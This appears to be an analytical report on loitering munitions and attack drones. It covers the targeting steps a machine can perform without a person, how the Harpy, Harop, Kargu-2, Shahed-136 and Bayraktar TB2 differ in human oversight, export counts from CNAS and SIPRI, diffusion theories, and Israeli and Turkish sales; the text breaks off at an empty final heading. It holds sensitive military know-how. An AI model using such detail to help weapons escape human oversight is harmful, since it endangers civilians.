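# How autonomous weapons practices spread through arms exports and use in war

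## What can a loitering munition do without a person?

A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft that can wait over an area for a target and destroys itself when it strikes. Models range from those that fit in a backpack and fly for about fifteen minutes to those that weigh over 100 kg and can fly for hours. Since about 2000, loitering munitions and other attack drones have spread from a few makers to dozens of armed forces and to non-state groups such as the Houthi movement in Yemen. Some loitering munitions can find and hit a target without an operator, so they come up constantly in the international debate on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

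In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) catalogued 24 loitering munitions from ten countries and found that manufacturers generally present them as weapons whose operator must authorise the strike. Models differ considerably in what they do by themselves before and after that authorisation, and the word "autonomous" in a sales brochure may refer to any of these functions.

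### Between the missile and the drone

An armed drone is a reusable aircraft that releases weapons and returns to base, normally flown by a remote crew. The United States first launched a Hellfire missile from a Predator drone in February 2001. In *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy*, Barrie, Ebert and colleagues (2021) counted at least 20 countries that had armed drones. A loitering munition, by contrast, carries its warhead inside its body and does not survive a strike. A one-way attack drone is also expendable, but it flies to its target, often at coordinates that someone entered before launch, without waiting or searching on the way.

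Not all writers divide the field this way. Gettinger (2023), in *One way attack*, uses "one-way attack drone" for the whole expendable family and treats loitering munitions as its most common member. Aviram (2025), in *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)*, puts everything under "loitering munitions", including Iranian weapons that fly to a fixed point. The narrower usage, which excludes such weapons, is more helpful for thinking about autonomy because they don't search for targets and so don't select them.

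Loitering munitions also differ from homing missiles in how long they can wait for a target. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares two weapons built to destroy air-defence sites. The HARM, a missile that homes on radar, can fly for about four and a half minutes and some 55 miles to find its target. The Israeli Harpy can search for two and a half hours and cover more than 300 miles, and its maker now advertises an endurance of nine hours. Whoever fires a HARM therefore needs a fairly good idea of where the radar is, while someone launching a Harpy needs only to believe that one will switch on somewhere in the area before the fuel runs out. Brookings likens such weapons to flying mines, and the comparison is fair in one respect, because a person decides on the attack well before anyone can say exactly what either weapon will hit.

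### Origins in the hunt for radars

The idea of a loitering munition that works without a person began as a way to attack air defences. In early 1973 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a project called AXILLARY to build cheap explosive drones that would circle until an enemy radar began searching the sky, then dive into the radar. Gettinger recounts that the planners left out the remote pilot to keep down cost and complexity. "We don't want a man in the loop," Brigadier General Lovic P. Hodnette Jr. of the US Air Force told Congress in March 1975, explaining that the service did not want to devote manpower and logistics to recovering the aircraft.

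So the earliest design was already an autonomous weapon in today's sense, and it was made autonomous to save money. This was also technically easy, because a working radar transmits signals, and a receiver tuned to the right frequencies can find it without an image of the scene.

American forces never got a usable weapon from AXILLARY or its successors, which ended because of budget cuts and increasingly complicated designs. Tacit Rainbow, a later US project for a loitering anti-radar missile, was tested extensively but never entered service, according to FORCE's *Unmanned and Intelligent*. Defense Update's *Loitering Weapons are making a Comeback* describes a joint Israeli-German radar-hunting drone of the early 1980s, which West Germany gave up in favour of a reconnaissance aircraft and Israel seems to have developed into the Harpy. Gettinger thinks the American programmes probably contributed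 to the Harpy too, so its exact origins remain uncertain. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) introduced the Harpy in the late 1980s, and it became the first commercial success of its kind. Iran took up the same idea in the 1980s with a weapon named Ababil.

The range of targets widened later. From the early 2010s, makers turned to small, camera-carrying models for infantry and special forces, and 14 of the 24 weapons in Bode and Watts's catalogue can attack people. The change in targets matters more for autonomy than the change in size, because a person seen from above through a small camera gives off no signal as distinctive as a radar's, which almost nothing civilian resembles.

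### The steps of an attack

An attack by any of these aircraft involves the same steps: navigate to the area, search it, detect an object, identify it, choose it as the target, approve the use of force, strike, and, if necessary, call off the strike. A person or a machine can do most of these steps, and designers have divided them between the two in many ways. An autonomous function is any step that the machine carries out without an operator's input at that moment.

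Navigation, which does not include choosing who or what to hit, is the step that machines took over first and most completely. The aircraft follows waypoints using satellite signals or inertial sensors, which estimate position from the aircraft's own movements. The Polish Warmate can fly a route that the operator has drawn, circle an area by itself, or head where the camera points. An executive at AeroVironment, the American maker of the small Switchblade munition, has explained that the operator indicates what the camera should look at and the onboard computer flies the aircraft.

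A person sets the search area and usually the length of the flight. Whether a person also does the searching depends on the sensor. An operator can search by watching video if the aircraft has a camera and a radio link, but a radar-seeking receiver provides nothing for a person to watch and scans by itself.

Detecting an object means registering that something is there, while identifying it means determining what it is. The onboard computer does both by comparing sensor data with a target profile, a stored pattern that represents a kind of object. For a radar, the profile can be a band of frequencies. For a tank, it might be a shape or a heat pattern, which requires automatic target recognition software. When it presented a 2017 study, SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that this sort of technology has existed since the 1970s and that its performance drops quickly in cluttered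 surroundings and bad weather. Recognition software has improved a good deal since then. Determining whether a person is a lawful target remains a harder problem, because the answer depends on what the person is doing and on the circumstances, and a stored pattern of shapes or heat contains neither.

Choosing a target and approving the strike are separate steps in principle. Software might mark three vehicles, an operator might pick one, and a commander might then authorise the strike. In practice, the operator often does both at once by placing a marker on the vehicle in the video, which starts the attack. An official at the Israeli firm Elbit has compared this to dragging an icon across a screen.

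The next stage is terminal guidance, the onboard steering that takes a weapon through the last stretch of its flight. According to Aviram, a camera-based seeker needs a person until lock-on, when the tracking software fixes on the object the operator has marked. The seeker can then follow that object without help. A passive radar seeker needs nobody at any point. When a drone with this kind of camera seeker steers its own final dive, a person has already chosen the target, though people often describe the drone as having found it itself.

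Many makers advertise an "abort" or "wave-off" function that lets an operator call off an attack, for example if a civilian walks into view. This requires a working radio link and someone watching. A munition can also break off an attack without an operator, but in a much narrower set of circumstances. For example, a Harpy that loses its target's radar signal can stop its dive and go back to circling.

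### Approving, stopping, or neither

Specialists usually sort weapons by whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Bode and Watts divide these categories into five levels, based on the work of the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The two highest levels are "in the loop". At the first, a person deliberates about a specific target before any attack, and at the second, a person chooses from a list of targets the system has produced. The next two are "on the loop". At the third level, the system finds a target and a person approves the attack, and at the fourth, the system selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack. At the fifth level, "out of the loop", the system selects and attacks targets without direct human involvement.

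The "on the loop" category includes both weapons that need an operator's approval to strike and weapons that an operator can only veto. If the operator hesitates or looks away, or the enemy jams the link, only the second kind will still strike. The labels are also used loosely. Manufacturers routinely advertise the approval of machine-found targets as "human-in-the-loop", and Bode and Watts report it under that name in their summary, though their table places it one category lower. It is safer to ask whether a person must approve each strike, can only stop it, or can do neither once the weapon is in the air.

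Even "neither" leaves some human oversight, meaning points at which a person chooses, approves, watches or can stop an attack. Someone decided to launch, drew the search area and loaded the profile. But those decisions come early, and the longer the flight and the larger the area, the less that person can predict about the eventual strike. The anti-personnel and anti-armour models in the catalogue have ranges of 5 to 50 km and stay up for between fifteen minutes and six hours, and a street can fill with people in far less time.

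Requiring a person to approve each strike doesn't guarantee much thought either. Bode and Watts warn that soldiers under fire may accept whatever the screen suggests. They cite a claim by WB Group, which makes the Warmate, that one operator can control up to ten of the aircraft at once. An operator watching ten video feeds still approves each strike, but with only a fraction of their attention.

### Five weapons compared

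The Harpy comes closest to the popular picture of an autonomous weapon. Before launch, its crew enters a route or coordinates for the loitering area and the radar frequencies to treat as hostile. The aircraft flies there and circles. If it detects a signal on one of those frequencies, it homes in on the source and explodes, without anyone having to look at the target first. The crew thus chooses the type of target and the area, but the aircraft selects the individual radar, and no one sets the time of the attack in advance. IAI developed a datalink for the Harpy in the early 2000s so that an operator could designate targets remotely, and Bode and Watts note that it is unclear whether any force has used the weapon in its autonomous mode.

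The Harpy is an autonomous weapon under the definition Bode and Watts use, which covers weapons that apply force automatically when sensor data match a stored profile. Barrie and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a "lethal autonomous weapon" must be able to sort legitimate targets from others in a complex environment and abort if the harm to civilians would be disproportionate. The Harpy does not meet this definition because a radio receiver cannot make those judgments. Weapons with cruder sensors are less likely to meet the stricter definition, even though crude sensors operating without human control are a large part of what critics worry about.

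IAI followed the Harpy with the Harop, which it unveiled in 2009. The Harop has a day-and-night camera and a two-way video link. It flies by itself to a holding area and circles there, but the operator chooses the target. Bode and Watts find four points of control: the operator sets the area, can redirect the aircraft in flight, inspects the target on video before authorising the attack, and can break off the dive and try again. IAI's sales brochure (2025) lists both "autonomous platform operation", which describes the flying, and "man-in-the-loop attack", which describes the strike.

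Besides the operator guidance that IAI describes, the Harop has an anti-radar homing system, which Airforce Technology, a trade publication, calls one of its two guidance modes. Barrie and colleagues also list passive radar homing among its sensors. If a crew relied on radar homing alone, the Harop would presumably work much as the Harpy does, so it is a mistake to classify it as purely operator-guided.

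The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a small rotor-driven craft for use at close quarters, with a warhead of at most 1.3 kg. In manual use, the operator watches video over a line-of-sight link, picks the target and orders the attack minutes or seconds before the strike. STM has also advertised image processing and machine learning for strikes on fixed and moving targets. *Slippery Slope* (2021), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, quotes the company as saying that the weapon can "autonomously fire-and-forget" once someone has entered target coordinates, and reports work on facial recognition.

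A munition that flies to set coordinates and explodes there does not select its own target. Image recognition could mean that software follows a vehicle the operator has marked, or that it finds and attacks a vehicle unprompted. It is unclear from the advertising which is meant. This matters because a UN panel suggested in 2021 that forces in Libya may have used the Kargu-2 without immediate human supervision.

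The human choice comes earliest with the Iranian Shahed-136. In its original form, it is a one-way attack drone, and planners choose the target before launch by entering its coordinates. Bondar (2026) describes the version that Russia first received in 2022. It used a satellite receiver to determine its position and an inertial unit to stay near its preset route when jamming disrupted the signal. It had no means of searching for targets and could not hit a moving one. Bode and Watts mention that it could possibly receive new coordinates in flight, but they left it out of their catalogue, partly because they doubted that it was a loitering munition. One Russian-built copy flew with a 4G modem taped to its tail fin in November 2023, so a description of the 2022 version may not apply to later ones.

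The Turkish Bayraktar TB2 is an armed drone whose remote crew watches its video, chooses each target during the flight and decides when to release a weapon. It carries day and infrared cameras, a laser designator for marking targets and small guided munitions. It can stay up for 27 hours, longer than any of the loitering munitions here, and it flies home after a strike.

| Weapon | Who chooses the target | When | What a person can do after launch |
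|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | People choose the area and the type of radar; the machine picks the radar | In flight, when a signal matches | Nothing in the basic mode; designate targets if it has a datalink |
| Harop | The operator, by video; the machine may do so in radar-homing mode | In flight, just before the attack | Redirect, approve, call off |
| Kargu-2 | The operator in manual use; unclear for the advertised recognition mode | Just before the attack, or before launch if by coordinates | In manual use, pick the target and order the attack |
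| Shahed-136 (original) | Planners | Before launch | Nothing, or possibly send new coordinates |
| Bayraktar TB2 | The remote crew | In flight, before each weapon release | Steer, watch, hold fire, bring it home |

A munition that can fly without a person cannot necessarily select a target without one. The original Shahed-136 could fly for hundreds of miles with no one in contact with it, but it could not select a target. Aviram calls both radar-homing and satellite-guided munitions potentially "fully autonomous", which is accurate about flight, since neither kind needs an operator after launch, but misleading about target selection. A satellite-guided drone goes where someone sent it, even if the people there have since left or others have arrived, while a radar-homing one attacks whatever emits a matching signal. Satellite-guided drones can kill the wrong people because of outdated or false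 information, and radar-homing ones can do so because of a bad match, so a rule written to prevent one of these failures would not necessarily prevent the other.

The comparison also relies heavily on what manufacturers say, and they have reasons to tell different audiences different things. Bode and Watts cite evidence given to a British parliamentary committee that arms companies play up autonomy in their marketing and play it down before bodies such as the United Nations. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom they quote, points out that the advertised autonomy often consists of flight corrections on the way to a target that a person has identified. But a weapon sold as operator-controlled may contain software that could work without the operator. An AeroVironment official said in early 2023 that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission more or less existed already.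 Whether anyone uses such a capability depends on orders and rules of engagement, which armed forces seldom publish. An advertised mode may indicate what a weapon can do, but it is poor evidence of how a crew used the weapon in a particular case.

### Three kinds of spread

News reports on "killer drones" often treat three developments as one, though they can happen separately. One is that more armed forces and armed groups own drones. A country that buys TB2 drones adds to this spread, but people still choose all of the targets.

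Autonomous functions also spread, as machines take over more steps of flight or attack. A software update can add target tracking to drones that a force already has, so this does not require new aircraft. A better autopilot also counts, even if it plays no part in targeting.

Human oversight falls when a person loses a real opportunity to choose, approve, watch or stop an attack. Autonomous functions make this possible but do not cause it by themselves. The Harop, for example, flies itself while an operator watches. Oversight can also fall without new technology, if a commander gives one operator ten aircraft to supervise instead of two. Export records can show where drones went, and technical descriptions give a rough idea of their functions. But to establish that oversight has fallen, one has to know what the crew could see, what their orders were and how long they had to decide.

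## How many have been sold, and by whom?

Suppliers transferred 736 military drones and loitering munitions across borders in 2001–10 and 1,734 in 2011–20, according to *Rising Demand and Proliferating Supply of Military UAS*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Press reports based on SIPRI data put the total for 2022–25 at 16,822. Loitering munitions and one-way attack drones made up 97% of these. The remaining 500 or so were reusable drones, no more per year than the average for all types in 2011–20. The comparison is rough because the two sources may count differently, but nearly all the growth seems to be in single-use aircraft.

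Which country leads this trade depends on whether one counts deals, aircraft, recipients or military value, and on the type of weapon.

### Counting deals

The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists 633 transfers of military-grade drones of every size from 1995 to 1 September 2023. These include sales, leases, gifts and cases in which a recipient passed drones on to someone else.

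JNS's *Israel the world leader in kamikaze drone sales, study finds*, a news agency report on the dataset, gives the figures by type. Israel made 22 transfers of loitering munitions, Iran 17, the United States 6 and Poland 4. For armed drones, Turkey made 47 transfers, China 34, the United States 12 and Iran 8. These make up only 150 of the 633 transfers, and much of the remainder consists of unarmed drones. The Filing Drawer's *droning on*, a personal newsletter post, charts all types together and shows the United States and Israel with the most transfers.

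The ranking of suppliers also depends on the period. Chinese sales peaked in 2014, and by 2021 Turkey had become the largest supplier. CNAS counted 69 armed-drone sales by Turkey, China and the United States since 2018 and attributed 65% of them to Turkey. Tank, in the round-table *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025), writes that Turkish drones make up 65% of the global military drone market. This looks like a misreading, because the CNAS figure excludes unarmed drones, loitering munitions and all other suppliers.

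A count of deals gives an order for ten munitions the same weight as an order for several thousand. The total also depends heavily on how a deal is defined. A study summarised by India's World found 275 drone transactions by the five dominant suppliers between 2001 and 2023, less than half the CNAS total, though CNAS includes smaller suppliers and starts six years earlier.

### Counting aircraft

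In October 2026 several news outlets, citing SIPRI, linked 86% of military drone exports in 2022–25 to the United States and Iran, but they disagreed about what the figure measured. Udinmwen (2026), in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia*, described it as the two suppliers' share of world exports, while a line promoting the same article claimed that 86% of exports "went to just two warzones". The Greek journalist Δημητράτος (2026), in *SIPRI*, wrote that the two countries had sold 16,822 drones between them.

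The Greek report lists 7,592 drones exported by the United States and 6,800 by Iran. Together these make 14,392, which is 86% of 16,822. So 16,822 must be the world total, and the 86% is the two suppliers' share of individual aircraft, not of money or deals. About 95% of the American drones went to Ukraine and 99% of the Iranian ones to Russia, so these two flows made up about 83% of world exports.

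Germany came third with 1,000 drones, Poland fourth with 690 and Turkey fifth with 381, leaving 359 for all other exporters combined. Israel, which heads the CNAS list for loitering munitions, therefore exported at most 359 drones of the counted types in those four years, as far as open sources show. Israel ranks lower here partly because this count leaves out its decades of sales before 2022, but mostly because the two counts use different units. Iran's deliveries to a single customer outnumber the combined sales of Israel, China and the smaller exporters in the period.

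SIPRI's counting rules also affect the totals. *Sources and methods* sets a minimum loaded weight of 150 kg for drones, but it classes one-way attack drones and loitering munitions as missiles, which have no minimum weight if they are powered and guided. SIPRI therefore counts a small Switchblade as one item, the same as a Bayraktar TB2, but does not count a 100 kg reconnaissance drone. An older version of the rules, in SIPRI's *Coverage*, set the minimum for reconnaissance drones at 20 kg, so totals published years apart may not cover the same aircraft. The 2022–25 figures also exclude commercial models and first-person-view (FPV) drones, the small craft that pilots steer through a video headset and that both sides use heavily in Ukraine.

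Totals that combine expendable and reusable aircraft can mislead. A TB2 delivered in 2022 may still be flying in 2026, whereas a Shahed-136 delivered that year has most likely exploded. Large numbers of expendable drones show how fast a war is consuming them, but are a poor guide to how many countries have acquired the capability.

Iran exported 2,002 drones in 2025 and the United States 402, though the true American figure could be higher. American military aid to Ukraine fell that year, but George, Djokic and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*, SIPRI's annual fact sheet, that growing secrecy about American deliveries to Ukraine has made reliable estimates difficult.

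### Recipients and military value

Turkey clearly has the most customers. It sold drones to 28 countries in 2022–25, and the TB2 made up 58% of the orders. *States operating armed MALE drones*, a list kept by the British campaign group Drone Wars, covers the larger reusable models. It includes 24 countries that have obtained their first armed drones from Turkey since the beginning of 2021, and eight more that already had armed drones and bought Turkish ones as well. Iran exported 18 times as many aircraft as Turkey but sent nearly all of them to one country.

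Regional counts may not show a change of supplier. Small Wars Journal (2026) recorded 291 Turkish and 247 American drones in Africa, but only 29 of the American ones date from after 2020.

None of these counts ranks suppliers by money, because governments and companies seldom disclose prices. The nearest substitute is SIPRI's trend-indicator value (TIV), which measures the military resources transferred rather than the price paid. It assigns each type of weapon a number based on production costs or, where those are unknown, on size, performance and technology. For example, one new F-15 fighter delivered to Qatar in 2025 counts as 75 million units.

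On this measure, George and colleagues put Iran's share of all major arms exports in 2021–25 at 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for Turkey, 4.4% for Israel and 42% for the United States. Russia received 73% of Iran's exports, so several thousand attack drones, together with the other missiles Iran supplied, made up about 0.2% of the world's arms trade. The measure was designed for tanks and fighters and gives little weight to cheap drones. The shares also cover every kind of major weapon, including ships and combat aircraft, so they do not rank countries by drone exports alone.

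| What is counted | Period | Order of suppliers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering-munition deals | 1995–2023 | Israel 22, Iran 17, United States 6, Poland 4 | CNAS data in JNS |
| Armed-drone deals | 1995–2023 | Turkey 47, China 34, United States 12, Iran 8 | CNAS data in JNS |
| Aircraft, 97% of them expendable | 2022–25 | United States 7,592, Iran 6,800, Germany 1,000, Poland 690, Turkey 381 | SIPRI data in Δημητράτος |
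| Volume of all major arms (selected suppliers) | 2021–25 | United States 42%, Israel 4.4%, Turkey 1.8%, Iran 0.3% | George and colleagues |

The number of recipients is probably the best measure of how far drone ownership has spread, since it shows how many forces can now do something they could not before. The number of aircraft is more useful for judging how much a supplier matters to a particular war.

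### What the counts leave out

No dataset records whether the version a country bought had autonomous modes, or whether its soldiers used them. For each deal, SIPRI lists the model, a description, the dates, the numbers ordered and delivered, and comments. The Vertical Flight Society's *Database of One-Way Attack Drones* (2023) lists each model's wingspan, weight, range, endurance and speed, but not who or what selects the target.

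One could try to fill the gap by looking up each model sold in a catalogue of functions, such as the one by Bode and Watts. This would give an upper limit at best, because exporters can remove functions from the version they sell or add them after delivery. A buyer of the Harop, for example, may not have the radar-homing mode. It is even harder to establish whether a crew used a mode.

The rapid growth in drone exports is poor evidence that autonomous targeting is also growing rapidly. Most of Iran's 6,800 exported drones were of the Shahed-136 type, and people choose that drone's targets before launch, at least in the original version.

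SIPRI's database also excludes captured weapons, most components and transfers of technology. A country that builds its own drones from imported motors and chips can arm itself on a large scale without appearing in it as a buyer.

### Who acquires them, and why

Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) gives the most influential account in political science of why some armed forces take up a new weapon quickly while others wait or never do so. His adoption-capacity theory starts from how much money and organisational change a weapon requires. The money required depends on the price of each unit and on whether the underlying technology has civilian uses, in which case private firms bear part of the expense. The organisational change required is how far a force has to alter its training, career paths and habits to use the weapon well. Horowitz judges a force's ability to make such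 changes by how much it spends on experimentation, how narrowly it defines its main task, and how old it is, since older organisations contain more people with reasons to block a change.

In this theory, how a weapon spreads depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, and few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing costs very little, but Horowitz found that long-established militant groups with settled methods were slower to adopt it than younger ones. A weapon that is both cheap and easy to fit into existing routines should spread fast and favour newcomers over dominant powers.

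In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that fears of drones spreading rapidly were exaggerated. They examined loitering munitions, reconnaissance drones and advanced combat drones, and found that even rich and technically advanced countries, including the United States, Britain, France and Germany, had struggled to build and use them. A working drone needs reliable engines, sensors and data links, and making them work together takes engineering experience that a country cannot simply buy. Using one well takes trained crews, maintenance, secure communications and analysts who can identify targets in video. The abandoned American radar-hunting weapons of the 1970s and 1980s fit this account well.

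The record since 2016 supports the reasoning better than the conclusion. Exports remain concentrated, with five countries supplying 98% of the aircraft in the SIPRI count, as one would expect if drones were hard to manufacture. But a country that cannot build an armed drone can buy one, and dozens have. Turkey offered quick delivery, and suppliers can sell training along with the aircraft, which partly lowers the organisational barrier. A list of owners also does not show who can use the drones effectively, since a government may own six TB2s but lack the necessary intelligence and communications.

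*Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017) uses regression analysis of data on countries' drones to test which factors are associated with having them. This method estimates each factor's association with the outcome while holding the others constant. Countries with territorial disputes or a terrorist threat were more likely to have drones, and technological capacity mattered as well. This is consistent with the idea that threats make countries want drones, while technological capacity determines which of those countries can get them.

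*Who's Prone to Drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) followed countries from 1994 to 2019 and separated the decision to pursue armed drones from success in obtaining them. Its main finding was that political system made little difference in the early years, but after China entered the export market around 2011, non-democracies became markedly more likely than democracies to seek and get armed drones. The United States had sold very few, partly because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among 35 states that restrains exports of missiles and large drones. China was not a member and sold to governments that the United States had turned down or that had not asked it.

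The timing makes this explanation persuasive, though a regression cannot prove it. Few countries had armed drones by 2019, so a handful of purchases could sway the estimates, and many of the non-democracies that bought Chinese drones were also wealthy or at war. The data also end in 2019, just before Turkey's drone exports boomed. Turkey's recent customers include Romania as well as Kuwait and Pakistan, so the link with buyers' political systems may have weakened. CNAS traces much of the newer interest in loitering munitions to Azerbaijan's victory in 2020, which also came after the data end.

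### Do the findings apply to cheap expendable drones?

Adoption-capacity theory applies fairly easily to small loitering munitions, because it treats cost and organisational change as variables. An infantry unit can launch one without a runway, a satellite link or a separate corps of remote pilots, and many of the parts come from the civilian market. Since these weapons require little money or organisational change, the theory predicts that they will spread fast, including to poorly funded groups. CNAS lists Hezbollah, the Houthis and Palestinian Islamic Jihad among the recipients of Iranian drones. CNAS (2024) found that in the war in Ukraine, innovations based on commercial technology quickly reached the enemy, and Russian forces were quick to follow in adopting improvised attack drones.

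Gilli and Gilli's industrial argument applies only partly here. Russia, one of the world's largest arms producers, imported Iranian one-way attack drones in 2022, which suggests that it could not immediately produce even a simple design itself. By late 2023, however, it was flying Russian-built copies. The delay lasted months, whereas a stealthy combat aircraft might have taken decades. The organisational demands change but largely remain. A force still has to find targets, train operators, replace thousands of lost aircraft and change radio frequencies when the enemy starts jamming them, and buying the munitions does not give it the ability to do any of this.

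The regression results are the hardest to extend to expendable drones. Their outcome variable is whether or not a country has armed drones, which suits expensive aircraft that governments buy in small numbers after long deliberation. For expendable drones, the important differences are in quantity. Russia and Ukraine would each count as a single adopter, although together they received more than four-fifths of all aircraft exported in 2022–25. The supply finding may also be weaker for small drones, since a government refused by one exporter can assemble its own from commercial parts.

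These studies also compare countries, so they leave out armed groups. Swed and Chavez write in *Violent Non-State Actors Usage of Drone Technology* that they are building a separate dataset from open sources because the conditions under which such groups adopt drones remain unclear. Political system and gross domestic product explain much about which states adopt drones, but militias have no direct equivalent of either. A foreign sponsor willing to supply the weapons may matter far more to them.

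## What do Israel and Turkey pass on with a sale?

A government that buys armed drones or loitering munitions usually gets more than the aircraft. The contract can cover ground stations, munitions, software, spare parts and repairs, and the seller may send instructors or technicians. Some recent deals include a factory in the buyer's country. Buyers could also pick up the seller's habits, such as how quickly a crew strikes after spotting a possible target or how many aircraft one person supervises. Sales are therefore a plausible way for one country's approach to human oversight to spread to another. Israel and Turkey are good test cases because Israel has exported loitering munitions since the 1990s and Turkey has had the most drone customers in recent years.

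### Harpy and Harop

Israel sold China the Harpy, a munition that hunts radars without an operator, in the 1990s. South Korea has also bought it, according to The War Zone's *Ship-Launched Version Of The Israeli Harop Suicide Drone*. Turkey became the first foreign customer for the camera-carrying Harop in 2005, according to DIMSE, a database of Israeli military exports. Azerbaijan and India bought it later. The public record is incomplete. Defence Blog's *Azerbaijan’s loitering munition spotted during military exercises* lists only Israel, Azerbaijan and India as known users, and The War Zone could not identify the Asian navy that is getting a ship-launched version.

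IAI promises "man-in-the-loop attack" for the Harop, but its sales brochure *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025) describes the older Harpy as "fully autonomous and independent". The basic Harpy has no approval step, so a country that buys it doesn't need Israeli instructors to teach it looser oversight. A Harop buyer has more choice over oversight, at least if the version sold includes the radar-homing mode as well as the camera. India used Harops on a large scale against Pakistan in May 2025, according to Globes' *Armenia unveils suicide drone resembling IAI’s Harop*, but its forces do not appear to have disclosed which mode their crews used.

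India, which took about a third of Israel's arms exports in 2020–24, also requires foreign companies to transfer production lines and technical knowledge under its "Make in India" policy. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, notes that this is turning India into an exporter that sometimes competes with Israel, including in Armenia. When Armenia displayed a munition resembling the Harop, the newspaper asked whether Israeli know-how had leaked. A similar shape is weak evidence of a leak, since anyone can copy an outline from photographs. The best-known case of an Israeli munition reappearing in another country's arsenal has the same problem.

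### The Harpys sold to China

Israel sold China about 100 Harpys in the 1990s, for $55 million according to UAS Vision's *China’s Replica of Original Shahed-136 Drone Bought from Israel*. The United States had approved the sale, according to a 2005 news report on DefenceTalk, but later quarrelled with Israel over servicing the aircraft. DIMSE reports that the Harpys appeared in a Chinese military exercise in 2002, and that Washington demanded Israel seize them when they were due for an upgrade in Israel in 2004. Israel replied that the United States had no claim on the aircraft because they contained no American components. China expected Israel to honour the agreement and repair or upgrade them, according to DefenceTalk's *Israel's China-U.S. weapons dilemma* (2004).

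The two governments also disagreed about what the work involved. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales*, Israel planned to supply spare parts, but American officials suspected an upgrade. They were particularly worried about new sensors that might find radar sites even when the radars were off. Switching off a radar, which often defeats a basic Harpy, would then no longer have been enough, though the aircraft would have had to recognise a radar on the ground without detecting its signal.

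To put pressure on Israel, Washington suspended cooperation on several projects, including the Joint Strike Fighter. The newspaper Ha'aretz reported that Washington had also demanded details of more than 60 Israeli security deals with China. On 16 August 2005 the two governments announced a classified understanding. Their public text, published in the U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., Israel Agree To Consult on Future Israeli Weapons Sales* (2005), gives no terms. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal*, Israel was to end the Harpy deal, compensate China and consult the United States about sensitive sales in future. It also agreed to follow parts of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary export-control regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods.

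A Pentagon spokesman said the understanding gave the United States no veto, but the Jerusalem Post's *Israel, US sign agreement ending tension over drones to China* reported that it was believed to amount to a veto over sales to certain countries. In practice the difference may have been small, given how much Israel relied on American technology and aid. Accounts also differ on what happened to the Chinese equipment. Ha'aretz reported in June 2005 that Israel would keep the components, but DIMSE records that Israel returned the drones without upgrading them. The two accounts may refer to different items.

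Twelve years later a Chinese version appeared. *China Unveils a Harpy-Type Loitering Munition* (Dombe, 2017) described a mock-up of the ASN-301 at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi as a near-copy of the Harpy, with the same delta wing and rear propeller. It also carries a passive seeker that homes in on radar signals, as the Harpy does. *China conducts vehicle-launched loitering munition live-fire exercise* (Mandal) reported that the Chinese command facing Taiwan had test-fired a truck-launched loitering munition, though it is not certain that this was the ASN-301. Army Recognition, a defence news site, now describes the ASN-301 as ready for field use. UAS Vision found no confirmed export contracts for it.

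American pressure stopped an upgrade but did not prevent China from building a weapon of the same kind. Outsiders cannot tell whether the pressure delayed the Chinese programme, or how much Chinese engineers learned from the aircraft they had bought. They could have measured the airframe easily, but the seeker and its software would have taken more work. This is still probably the clearest case of an autonomous targeting function spreading after an Israeli export. China imitated the weapon many years after the contract and did not need instruction in how Israeli crews worked.

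### The TB2 and its customers

Turkey also began as a customer, buying ten Israeli Heron surveillance drones in 2010, according to Crisis Group's *Türkiye’s Growing Drone Exports* (2024). Péria-Peigné notes in *TB2 Bayraktar* (2023) that Turkish manufacturers often modelled their own drones on Israeli ones. Arms embargoes, starting with the American one after Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus, gave the country a reason to make its own weapons. The most successful Turkish drone manufacturer is Baykar, a private company run by two brothers, one of them President Erdoğan's son-in-law.

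By January 2026, Baykar had signed export contracts with 36 countries for the TB2 and 16 for the Akinci, a larger armed drone (Baykar, 2026). These contracts covered 37 countries in total, so all but one of the Akinci buyers had also signed for the TB2. The company reported $2.2 billion in exports for 2025, or 88% of its revenue. Outside counts of customer countries are lower, partly because countries sign contracts before they receive the drones. Shephard Media's *Bayraktar TB2* counts 31 countries that operate the drone, including Turkey, and Shephard Media's *Baykar's Akinci* counts 11 foreign customers for the Akinci.

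Most of the TB2 fleets are small. Shephard Media lists 77 TB2s for Ukraine, 60 for the United Arab Emirates and 24 for Poland, but only six each for Niger, Pakistan and Qatar, and three for Togo. A force with three aircraft can watch a stretch of border, but it will have few experienced crews and little reason to set up its own training school, so it will probably keep relying on the seller for instruction.

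Price is a large part of the TB2's appeal. Crisis Group puts it at about $5 million, compared with an estimated $20 million for an American MQ-9 Reaper. But Péria-Peigné considers the TB2's performance average and points out that it carries less than 100 kg and has no satellite link, so it must stay within 150 km of its control station. The buyer therefore needs crews close to the fighting and can't run the aircraft from another continent, as the United States does with its Reapers.

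The TB2 also gained publicity after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when videos of TB2s destroying Russian vehicles circulated widely. "No fancy PR campaign could have had that impact," a Turkish industry representative told Crisis Group. A running list kept by Oryx (2021), a website that tracks military equipment, shows four new foreign users in 2021 and at least nine in 2022. But some of the 2022 users had ordered earlier. Poland, for example, announced its purchase in May 2021. The videos from Ukraine probably sped up an export drive already under way after the fighting in Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh.

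### Training, parts and dependence

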